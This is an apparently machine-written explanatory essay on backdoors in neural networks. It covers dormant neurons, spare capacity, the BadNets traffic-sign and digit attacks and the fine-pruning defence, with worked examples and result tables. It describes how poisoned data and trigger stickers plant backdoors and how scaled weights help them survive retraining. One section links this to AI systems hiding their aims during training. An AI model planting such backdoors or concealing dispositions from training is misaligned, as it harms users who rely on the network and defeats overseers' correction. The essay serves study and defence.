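# Dormant neurons, spare capacity and the location of backdoors in neural networks

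## Backdoors, dormant neurons and three meanings of spare capacity

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains or writes into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Several research groups began to study backdoors in deep networks in 2017, mostly in image classifiers. They found that a network could carry a backdoor and still do its main task about as well as before, so it seemed that some part of the network had been free to take on the extra behaviour. Researchers called this spare capacity and looked for it first in neurons that stay silent on ordinary inputs, but the term now covers several different things.

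### What a neuron does

A neural network passes its input, say the pixel values of a photograph, through a stack of layers. Each layer holds many neurons, and each neuron turns the numbers arriving from the layer below into a number of its own, called its activation. In the networks of the early backdoor experiments the rule was

activation = ReLU(weights × inputs + bias).

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products and adds a fixed number, the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. Inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the neuron is active. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the next layer's sums for that input. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines "active"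 as an output above zero and "dormant" as an output of exactly zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, one set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations. The paper counts each such map, or channel, as one neuron.

Training runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error and adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces it. The adjustment to a neuron's weights is proportional to the slope of ReLU at that neuron's input. This slope is zero when the neuron is silent, so an example on which a neuron is silent does not change its weights.

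### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored detector for American traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign photographs to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy across the three kinds of sign was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies.

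The 89.3% is the detector's clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs (those without the trigger) that it gets right. The 90.3% is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. When an attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to clean accuracy. A network that gets 80% of clean inputs and 20% of triggered inputs right would score 75%.

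Clean accuracy is also the usual measure of how much a backdoor harms a network, but it is a coarse one. It falls only when the network gets more test inputs wrong. A backdoor could make the network less confident in its correct answers, or use up capacity that a later task would have needed, without changing clean accuracy.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and the choice of sample

Pruning removes neurons or single weights from a trained network, usually by setting them to zero. Ablation is the same operation done as an experiment, to see what the removed part was doing. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually brief and on less data. Both pruning and fine-tuning serve as defences against backdoors and as ways to locate them. A neuron is a backdoor neuron if removing it weakens the backdoor, whatever it does on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that gradient descent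 changes only neurons that at least one training input activates. Fine-tuning on clean data would therefore leave a backdoor unchanged if it were located in neurons that clean inputs never activate.

That reasoning holds only when activations are exactly zero. Many newer networks use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and these seldom output exactly zero, so researchers have to pick a cut-off below which a neuron counts as dormant. *PRIME* (2026), on controllers for drone communication networks, scales each neuron's activation by its layer and sets the cut-off at 0.5. In three of the four hidden layers, more neurons fell below the cut-off than had stopped receiving sizeable corrections from training. The extra neurons had almost no output but were still learning, so a neuron can be dormant in this looser sense and still be changed by fine-tuning.

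Dormancy also depends on the inputs, so a neuron that is dormant on one sample may activate on another. In the language models of *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one factual question stayed inactive across the whole test set. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) used a much bigger sample, over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text, and found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model more than 70% of neurons never activated. The paper left open whether such a neuron is unable to activate or responds to a pattern too rare to have appeared in the sample.

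Testing on several kinds of text gives stronger evidence that a neuron is dead. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) searched the open language model Rnj-1 for dead neurons on four collections of web text, code and mathematics. About 5,630 of its 524,288 neurons met their criteria on each collection, and over 99% of these were the same neurons every time. For most purposes, this is good evidence that the neurons do nothing. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors, because attackers choose triggers that clean data will not contain. For example, a neuron that activates only on a yellow sticker looks dead on photographs without one.

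### Three layers of four neurons

Spare capacity is a network's ability to learn something more without getting worse at its main task. Liu and colleagues inferred from the success of backdoor attacks that the attacked networks had "spare learning capacity", and they looked for it in dormant neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) still uses this idea to explain pruning as a defence, saying that a backdoor "hides in that unused capacity". But spare capacity can take the form of idle units, unused directions or redundancy, and a layer of four neurons is enough to show the differences. In each example below, the network combines the activations a₁ to a₄ into one score. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means "speed limit".

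Idle units are neurons that the main task does not use. Suppose neuron 4 outputs zero on every clean photograph, and a stop sign produces the activations (3, 1, 2, 0). The score is a₁ − a₂ + a₃ + w·a₄, which is 4 for any weight w because a₄ is zero. If an attacker sets w to −5 and arranges for a sticker to raise a₄ to 2, the stop sign with the sticker scores 4 − 10 = −6 and is classified as a speed limit sign, while the scores of clean photographs stay the same. Idle units can also be active. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) constructs a network with twice the necessary neurons, in which the extra half is active but has outgoing weights of zero, so the network computes the same function as it would without them.

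Unused directions are combinations of activations that clean inputs never produce, even if every neuron is active. For example, suppose two stop signs give activations (3, 2, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 3, 3), and a speed limit sign gives (2, 3, 2, 3). The score is a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄, so the stop signs score 2 and the speed limit scores −2. All four neurons are necessary, because the first stop sign scores −1 without neuron 1 or neuron 3, and the speed limit scores +1 without neuron 2 or neuron 4. But suppose that on every clean photograph, as on these three, the first two activations have the same sum as the last two. Then a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄ is always zero on clean inputs, and an attacker can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any clean result. Subtracting it twice changes the weights from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (−1, −3, 3, 1), and the three photographs still score 2, 2 and −2. Now suppose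 a sticker raises neurons 1 and 2 by one each, so that the first stop sign gives (4, 3, 3, 2). It still scores 2 under the old weights, but it scores −2 under the new ones.

Fine-tuning the score's weights on clean photographs would not undo this, because each correction to those weights is a multiple of a clean activation pattern, and clean patterns have no component along the unused direction. Fine-tuning the earlier layers as well could change the patterns, so the protection is not absolute. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) develops the same geometry into a general theory, in which a network ends up "learning two classifiers in one".

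Redundancy means that several parts do the same work, so some could be removed even though all are in use. Suppose neuron 1 responds to red, neuron 2 to octagons, neuron 3 to white and neuron 4 to rectangles. Stop signs give activations such as (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0), speed limit signs give (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and the score is a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄. The network still classifies every photograph correctly if any one neuron is removed, but stop signs score zero if neurons 1 and 2 are both removed. No neuron is idle, and no weighted sum of the activations stays at zero on all clean inputs, so any change to the weights shifts some clean score. An attacker could still repurpose neuron 2 for a backdoor, so that it no longer responds to octagons. Clean accuracy might not change, but the network would recognise stop signs by colour alone and would miss one with faded paint.

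Three common tests give a different set of results on each layer:

| Layer | Is any neuron silent on all clean inputs? | Can one neuron go without a wrong clean answer? | Does some weighted sum stay at zero on clean inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle unit | yes | yes | yes |
| Unused direction | no | no | yes |
| Redundancy | no | yes | no |

So a researcher who prunes part of a layer and sees no drop in performance can't tell from that result whether the pruned units were idle or redundant. Even the last column can understate the available room, because no clean photograph strongly activates both neurons 1 and 3 in the redundant layer, and a neuron in the next layer could respond to exactly that combination.

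The confusion between idleness and redundancy arises in real models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's, help to write that name. Removing all three cuts the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added up. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant part on its activation, on the output's sensitivity to it and on the effect of removing it alone. The two can be told apart only by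 removing the main part first. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls arrangements that hide components from removal tests OR-gate redundancy, after the logic gate that switches on when either input is on. A backdoor that overwrote such backups would appear to do no harm on clean inputs until the main heads failed.

Unused directions have to be measured separately from idle neurons, because a layer can spread its output over most directions while some of its neurons never fire. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, recorded ten million activation vectors at each of several points in language models and computed their effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for the outputs of attention layers. It was around 90% for the outputs of the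 layers that contain the neurons, and also for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The remaining 40% in attention outputs is not empty, because nearly three quarters of the directions there still had more than 1% of the strength of the strongest one, and other layers can write to directions that attention barely uses.

The form a network's spare capacity takes seems to depend partly on accidents of training. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths and varied the spread of the initial weights. Changing the spread shifted the balance between neurons that could simply be removed and neurons whose activity was a linear combination of other neurons' activity. They call the second kind "redundant", though in the terms used above these neurons indicate unused directions. Evidence about where one network's spare capacity lies is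 therefore a weak guide to where another's lies.

### Could a hidden behaviour live there for free?

A trained network may have spare capacity that its main task does not use, and a second, hidden way of behaving might fit there without harming that task. A backdoor that makes a network read stop signs as speed limits is a small behaviour. A latent policy, a way of choosing actions that a network could follow but does not show under ordinary conditions, would presumably need much more capacity, both to recognise the right occasion and to work out what to do. Whether it fits depends on the kind and amount of spare capacity, and unchanged clean accuracy on one test set is not enough to show that the main task is unharmed.

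The answer is relevant to the debate over whether AI systems would hide their aims during training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that hiding its aims requires a system to do extra reasoning, which training might select against, but that the effect could be too small to matter if the selection pressure is weak. Training tends to remove a hidden disposition that makes a system worse at its task, but may leave one that doesn't hurt performance.

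## The first finding: digit and traffic-sign classifiers, 2017

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg treated the backdoor as a risk of outsourcing training. Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so a user may fix the design (the number of layers and the size of each) and pay someone else to find the weights. The user then tests the returned network on a private set of clean images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. Gu and colleagues asked whether a dishonest trainer could return weights that pass this test but contain a backdoor.

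### One network doing the work of three

The user has fixed the network's design, so the trainer can change only the weights. If the trainer could change the design, the attack would be easy. The trainer could put two copies of the network side by side, one giving the correct labels and the other giving the attacker's labels, and add a third network that detects the trigger and selects which copy's answer to output. With the design fixed, the attack depends on whether one network can perform all three functions.

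Even if it can, this doesn't show that an ordinary network has room for a second one of its own size, because a merged network doesn't have to do everything twice. A copy that labels every 3 as a 4 still has to recognise the 3, as the clean copy does. The extra work is to detect the trigger and change the answer at the end. The room a backdoor needs therefore depends on how much of the main task's work it can reuse.

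*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a harder case. The network's main task is to read a two-digit number. One trigger makes it add the two digits instead, and another makes it multiply them, so an image of 73 gives 10 or 21. The network got 95.17% of the sums and 95.47% of the products right. These hidden tasks differ more from the main task than swapping a label does, though both still start from the same two recognised digits.

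### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with a network that classifies 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a layer of 512 neurons, and an output layer with one score per digit. When trained on unpoisoned data, it classified 99.5% of test images correctly.

The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image. This helps the attacker because a neuron that responds only to brightness there never fires on a clean digit and so cannot affect its classification. They inserted the backdoor as they had with the stop signs, by adding the trigger to relabelled copies of some training images and retraining the network with these copies included. In some cases they also had to change the step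 size or the number of images per training step to get the training error to settle.

In each of 90 separate attacks, the trigger made the network classify one digit as another. Error on clean images stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without a backdoor. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%.

The all-to-all attack was more demanding, because the trigger had to make the network classify every digit as the next one up. The backdoor had no detectable effect on clean error, which averaged 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network. That difference is about two images in the standard test set of 10,000. The error on triggered images was 0.56%. Results for single digits moved in both directions, as the error on clean 4s rose from 0.20% to 0.40% and the error on clean 7s fell from 0.58% to 0.39%. These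 are also changes of about two images, since the test set has about a thousand images of each digit.

As the share of triggered images in the training set rose from 10% to 33% and then 50%, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The two behaviours may have competed for the same neurons, or training may have given clean images less weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

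Later work found that such networks could hold many more backdoors. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues gave every output label its own trigger. A digit classifier and a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign both learned all their triggers without losing clean accuracy. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the average attack success rate dropped clearly once more than 15.6% of the labels had triggers.

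To locate the backdoor in the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues plotted the first layer's filters, which are small sets of weights that slide across the image. In both the single-pixel and the pattern network, some filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They took this as a sign that deeper layers would encode the trigger's presence sparsely, in a few neurons.

A detector alone can't produce the all-to-all behaviour. Suppose the trigger raised the activations of a few neurons in the last hidden layer by fixed amounts and didn't affect the rest. It would then add the same amounts to the ten output scores on every image: b₀ to the score for 0, b₁ to the score for 1, and so on. A clean 0 scores highest on 0, so a triggered 0 can come out as 1 only if b₁ is larger than b₀. Likewise, b₂ must be larger than b₁, and so on up to b₉. But a triggered 9 has to come out as 0, so b₀ must also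 be larger than b₉, which is impossible. Some neurons must therefore respond to the trigger and the digit together. Pictures of first-layer filters can't show whether those neurons were previously inactive or already responded to clean digits.

### Traffic signs

The traffic-sign detector was much larger. It used Faster R-CNN, a standard design for finding and naming objects in photographs, with five convolutional layers followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons that classify each sign. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of American roads, with signs in three classes. Besides the yellow square, they tried stickers of a bomb and a flower, and scaled each sticker in proportion to the sign. In the first set of attacks, the sticker made the detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

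| Accuracy (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with sticker classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class into which the backdoor moves stop signs, fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12.0 with the bomb and 3.6 with the flower. Gains on warning signs offset part of this loss, and a user who checked only the average would have missed it. With the bomb, the plain mean of the three classes fell from 89.7% to 85.4%, while the published average, which presumably gives more weight to classes with more images, fell from 90.0% to 87.1%. Gu and colleagues trained one network per sticker,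 so chance may account for some of these differences, but all three networks did worse on speed-limit signs.

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In a second set of attacks, the sticker made the backdoored network assign any sign to a randomly chosen wrong class. With the yellow square, this network classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The honest network got 82.0% of the same images right, so the sticker lowers accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor. On clean signs, the backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4%, 3.6 points below the honest network's.

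### Averaging the activations

Gu and colleagues did not find trigger filters in the early layers of the traffic-sign networks. They suggested that this was partly because signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network might build up its detector over several layers. More recent measurements are consistent with a trigger signal that changes form with depth. In *InstantForget* (2026), a small BadNets-type patch changed activations in only a small part of the image early in the network, but across the whole image by the last block. These measurements cover positions in the image and do not show how many neurons were involved.

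They then examined the last convolutional layer of the random-target network, which has 256 channels. They averaged each neuron's activation over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted the clean averages from the triggered ones. Three groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues concluded that these neurons fire "if and only if the backdoor is present" and that the trigger doesn't affect the other neurons.

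The averages support only a weaker claim, that these neurons had low average activity on clean images. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so a clean average of exactly zero would mean that it output zero for every clean image in the sample. But Gu and colleagues showed the averages as colours, on a scale from 0 to about 50. A neuron that outputs 50 on one clean image in a hundred and zero on the rest averages 0.5, which looks the same as zero on that scale. The claim about the other neurons is also doubtful. In the 2019 journal version, the scale for the differences runs from about −20 to 40, which suggests that some neurons became less active when the sticker was present.

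A difference between averages can also miss neurons whose changes cancel out. If the sticker raises a neuron by 10 on stop signs and lowers it by 10 on warning signs, and the two are equally common, the difference is zero. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, avoid this by comparing each image with its own triggered version before averaging. Their trigger-activated change for channel k is

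TAC(k) = average over images x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(δ(x))‖,

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's map of activations for image x, δ(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and the bars stand for the ordinary distance between the two maps. The neuron in the example would score 10. In a classifier of small photographs with a BadNets backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found a few channels with extremely high values in some layers, so the concentration that Gu and colleagues saw did not depend on their cruder measure. The quantity is still in use, as the title of *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) shows.

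### Swedish signs

The last experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. In the scenario, a user downloads the backdoored American network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the later layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network built the same way from an American network without the backdoor. On signs with the sticker, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%.

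The user left the convolutional layers unchanged, so the same neurons fired when a Swedish sign carried the sticker. The network could still detect the sticker, but the learned response, picking a wrong American label, was at least partly in the layers that the user discarded. Accuracy probably dropped for a simpler reason. If a neuron is silent on the clean Swedish images, training never corrects its outgoing weights, and they keep their random starting values. A sticker that activates the neuron then adds noise to the new classifier's scores.

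Gu and colleagues next tried to strengthen the effect by multiplying the incoming weights and biases of the three groups of neurons by a factor k before the user's retraining.

| k | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with sticker (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
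| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The headline result is for k = 20, where accuracy with the sticker is 25 points below the honest network's. Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy drops by 3%, but by their own figures it is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 below the unstrengthened network's.

The clean column is the more informative one for the question of dormancy. Multiplying both the weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by k multiplies its activation by k, and k times zero is still zero. If these neurons had been silent on every clean Swedish image, the retraining would have gone the same way for any k, apart from random variation. Instead clean accuracy fell at every step, by 15.5 points in all. So at least some of the neurons fired on clean Swedish images, if only weakly or rarely. (The 2017 version mentions only the weights. Scaling those without the bias could push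 a silent neuron over its threshold, and the inference would be weaker.)

### From response to cause

The activation maps show which neurons respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues did not remove any of these neurons, so they did not test whether the backdoor depended on them. A neuron can respond to the trigger without the backdoor depending on it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews experiments on a similar question, whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more for accuracy than other neurons do. Removing neurons one at a time suggested that these selective neurons mattered no more than the others, and perhaps less, but a study of language networks found that removing selective neurons did more damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy can make the removal of single neurons misleading.

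Current practice is to intervene in both directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with a backdoor that makes them switch to another language. It first looks for internal features that respond to the trigger. It then sets those features to zero on triggered prompts, to see whether the switching stops, and adds them to prompts without the trigger, to see whether it starts. The Swedish experiment also intervened, by multiplying the neurons' weights, but this shows only that the neurons can affect the output, not that the backdoor would fail without them.

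Wang and colleagues ran something close to the missing test on their own BadNets-style networks. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the difference in activation between clean and triggered images. When they kept only the top 1% and set the others to zero, the backdoor still worked. But in the traffic-sign network, they had to remove nearly 30% of the neurons, highest-ranked first, to bring the attack success rate close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. The highest-ranked neurons were enough to run the backdoor, but lower-ranked ones could run it too, so the backdoor itself had redundancy. In the last convolutional layer, the kind of layer Gu and colleagues had examined, removing at most 8% of the neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

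So the 2017 measure did identify neurons that matter, though they were not necessarily dormant. In the traffic-sign network of Wang and colleagues, the top 1% of neurons had an average activation of about 43 on clean images and 304 on triggered ones. The overlap between the neurons used by clean images and those used by the backdoor also depends on how the attacker trains the network. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) changed settings such as the learning rate and the starting weights, and obtained networks in which clean images also activated the backdoor neurons.

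Gu and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by suggesting that defenders look for parts of a network that never activate during validation and inspect what they do. The following year, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg went further and removed such neurons.

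## Removing the silent neurons: the fine-pruning experiments, 2018

Liu and colleagues reasoned that the success of backdoor attacks "implies that the victim DNNs [deep neural networks] have spare learning capacity". They relied on Gu and colleagues' activation maps to locate that capacity, and argued that the attack takes over neurons that are dormant on clean inputs and uses them to recognise the trigger and cause the misbehaviour. If so, a defender could disable a backdoor by deleting the dormant neurons, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

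The attack's success shows that the network had room to learn both behaviours, but not that the room was in its dormant neurons. It could have been in unused directions or redundancy instead, and deleting the dormant neurons would then leave the backdoor in place. Deleting them therefore tests where the room was, as well as serving as a defence.

### Three backdoored networks

Liu and colleagues reimplemented three recent backdoor attacks. As in *BadNets*, the attacker trains the network and the user tests it on private clean inputs, but here the attacker may also set weights by hand.

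The face-recognition attack comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), in which an attacker wears an accessory so that a face-recognition system mistakes them for someone else. Liu and colleagues used one particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Their DeepID network has three convolutional layers, followed by two parallel branches that rejoin in the last two layers. They used 100 pictures of each of 1,283 people and kept a tenth of the pictures for testing. To insert the backdoor, they superimposed the sunglasses on the faces of 180 randomly chosen people and labelled them all as one target person. The trained network recognised 97.8% of clean faces correctly and classified every test face with the sunglasses as the target. For example, it classified a picture of the actor Mark Wahlberg with the sunglasses as the actress A.J. Cook.

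The speech network recognises spoken digits using AlexNet, an image-classifier design with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The trigger is a fixed noise pattern added to the recording. It makes the network report the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0, as in the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 3,000 clean recordings and 300 triggered ones. It classified 99% of clean test recordings correctly, but the backdoor worked on only 77% of triggered ones.

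For the traffic-sign network, Liu and colleagues repeated Gu and colleagues' random-target attack, in which a Post-it note on a sign makes the detector assign it to any wrong class. They added a copy with the note for each of the 6,889 training images. Clean accuracy was 85%. The attack success rate, calculated as the proportional fall in accuracy when the note is present, was 99.2%, so the network correctly classified fewer than 1% of the signs with a note.

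### Removing neurons from the least active up

The pruning defence needs only the network and some clean inputs.

1. Run the network on the clean inputs and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Remove neurons one after another, starting with the lowest average, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a limit set beforehand.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. They chose it because later convolutional layers encode features sparsely, so removing a neuron there has more effect on the network's behaviour.

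"Fine-Pruning" describes three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. The second removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. The third begins to remove neurons that clean inputs use, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

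In all three networks, the attack success rate fell sharply once the defence had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. That range is roughly 174 to 210 of the 256 channels in the speech network's last convolutional layer. When Liu and colleagues kept removing channels until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

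These experiments supplied the causal test missing from the 2017 work. Removing neurons that clean inputs barely activate destroyed most of the backdoor and did little harm to the main task. It would not have had this effect on a backdoor spread evenly over the neurons that the main task relies on. The 35% attack success rate left in the traffic-sign network overstates what remained of the backdoor, because the yellow square lowered accuracy even in Gu and colleagues' backdoor-free detector, from 90.0% to 82.0%. By the same formula, that drop is an attack success rate of about 9%.

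The share of neurons that could be removed is less informative. Engineers had already been pruning networks for years to reduce the computation they need, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of neurons could be removed without loss of accuracy. Removable neurons are therefore not a sign of a backdoor. They may not all have been idle either, because a network with redundancy would also tolerate their removal. The 4% limit on lost accuracy is also generous, since it allows the traffic-sign network to misclassify about 70 more of its 1,724 test images.

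### A puzzle in the order of removal

The ranking uses only clean inputs. A neuron that never activates and a neuron that activates only on the trigger both have a clean average of exactly zero, so the ranking cannot order them. Yet in the three phases, pruning removes the neurons that no input activates before it removes those that the trigger activates.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons whose average activations on clean inputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.02, 0.03, 4 and 9, and the trigger raises the seventh and eighth to 50. If neurons are pruned from the lowest average up, the first six removals change nothing, the next two disable the backdoor, and the ninth lowers clean accuracy. The three phases are distinct, and the backdoor fails once 80% of the layer is gone. Now suppose the seventh and eighth neurons also average exactly zero. Eight neurons are then tied, so their order of removal is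 arbitrary, and the backdoor might fail after two removals or survive until the eighth.

There are at least two possible explanations for why the collapse came so late in all three networks. The backdoor neurons may have been slightly active on clean inputs, enough to rank above the idle ones. Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish signs is some evidence for this, because multiplying the trigger neurons' weights affected clean accuracy. Or the backdoor may have been redundant, so that it kept working until the defence had removed nearly all of its neurons. Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network fits this explanation better, because 1% of a layer could run the backdoor but nearly 30% had to be removed to stop it. Both may be true. But if backdoor neurons are slightly active on clean inputs, the argument that ordinary further training can't reach them is weaker.

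### A neuron that clean data cannot change

Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious alternative to pruning. It takes more computation than pruning but much less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning the networks in these experiments took minutes on powerful hardware, while training AlexNet from scratch can take days. But Liu and colleagues argued that fine-tuning would miss a backdoor in dormant neurons, because clean inputs don't activate those neurons and so their weights would stay the same.

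Take a neuron with the activation

a = max(0, 2t + 0.1x − 1),

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and x is some ordinary property of the input, such as brightness, between 0 and 1. The neuron contributes v·a to a score in the next layer, where v is its outgoing weight. On a clean input the sum inside the brackets lies between −1 and −0.9, so a is zero. With the trigger the sum lies between 1 and 1.1, and the neuron is active whatever x is.

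Fine-tuning changes each weight by an amount proportional to the gradient, the rate at which the error E changes with that weight. For this neuron the gradients are

- for the weight on t: ∂E/∂a · s · t
- for the weight on x: ∂E/∂a · s · x
- for the bias: ∂E/∂a · s
- for the outgoing weight v: ∂E/∂(score) · a

where s is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. On every clean input both s and a are zero, so all four gradients are zero. The neuron keeps the values 2, 0.1, −1 and v however long the defender trains and however large the steps are, since any step size multiplied by zero is zero. When the trigger next appears, the neuron still outputs between 1 and 1.1.

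Pruning removes this sort of neuron because its average activation on clean data is the lowest possible. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods into fine-pruning, in which the defender prunes the network and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. The pruning is meant to remove the neurons that fine-tuning can't change, and the fine-tuning is meant to restore the clean accuracy lost in pruning.

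The argument depends on exact silence. Change the bias from −1 to −0.05, and the neuron fires on clean inputs whenever x is above 0.5. Its output never exceeds 0.05 on these inputs, and if x is spread evenly it averages 0.0125, against about 2 with the trigger. On a plot of average activations it would look dormant. But on half of the clean inputs the gradients for the bias, the weight on x and the outgoing weight are no longer zero, and fine-tuning can start to change them. (The weight on t still stays fixed, because t is zero on every clean input.)

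### What fine-tuning did to the face backdoor

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on all three networks. The figures for pruning alone are for the 4% limit.

| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech recognition | 77.0 | 13 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

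Fine-pruning did at least as well as either method alone on every network, with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. Clean accuracy stayed at 97.8% for faces, fell from 99.0% to 98.8% for speech, a difference of three or four recordings, and rose from 84.9% to 87.3% for traffic signs. The rise suggests that the backdoored traffic-sign network had been below its best on clean signs, possibly because half of its training images had wrong labels, though extra training might also have improved a network without a backdoor. The comparison doesn't include versions of the three networks trained without backdoors, so it doesn't show how much the backdoors had lowered clean accuracy.

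The results for the traffic-sign network roughly match the zero-gradient argument. Fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%, while combining it with pruning worked far better. The speech network fits the argument less well. Fine-tuning should not have affected its backdoor neurons, but fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate by over two fifths.

Fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate on the face network from 100% to zero and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. If the backdoor had depended on neurons with zero gradient, and nothing else had changed, it would have survived intact. Yet Liu and colleagues used this network's activation plots as their example of clearly visible backdoor neurons. They note that fine-tuning "does not always work", which is true of the speech and traffic-sign networks, but they don't explain why it worked here.

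The missing explanation could be that clean faces weakly activate the trigger neurons. The trigger is a pair of sunglasses, an everyday object, and if some people in the clean data wore similar ones, their pictures would partly activate those neurons while carrying the correct labels. Nobody seems to have checked this for the 2018 network.

Fine-tuning may instead have disabled the trigger neurons through their inputs, without changing their own weights. In a real network, t is the output of earlier neurons, which also respond to clean images and which fine-tuning does change. Suppose it changes them so that the sunglasses now produce t = 0.45 instead of 1. The sum in the example becomes 0.9 + 0.1x − 1, which is never above zero, so the neuron is silent on triggered inputs too. The layers after it can also change. The face network passes its convolutional output through two branches before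 the final layers, and fine-tuning could reduce the weight given to the trigger signal by neurons there that are active on clean faces.

Either way, the zero-gradient argument is correct about an exactly silent neuron but doesn't settle what happens to a whole network.

### Later measurements of the gradients

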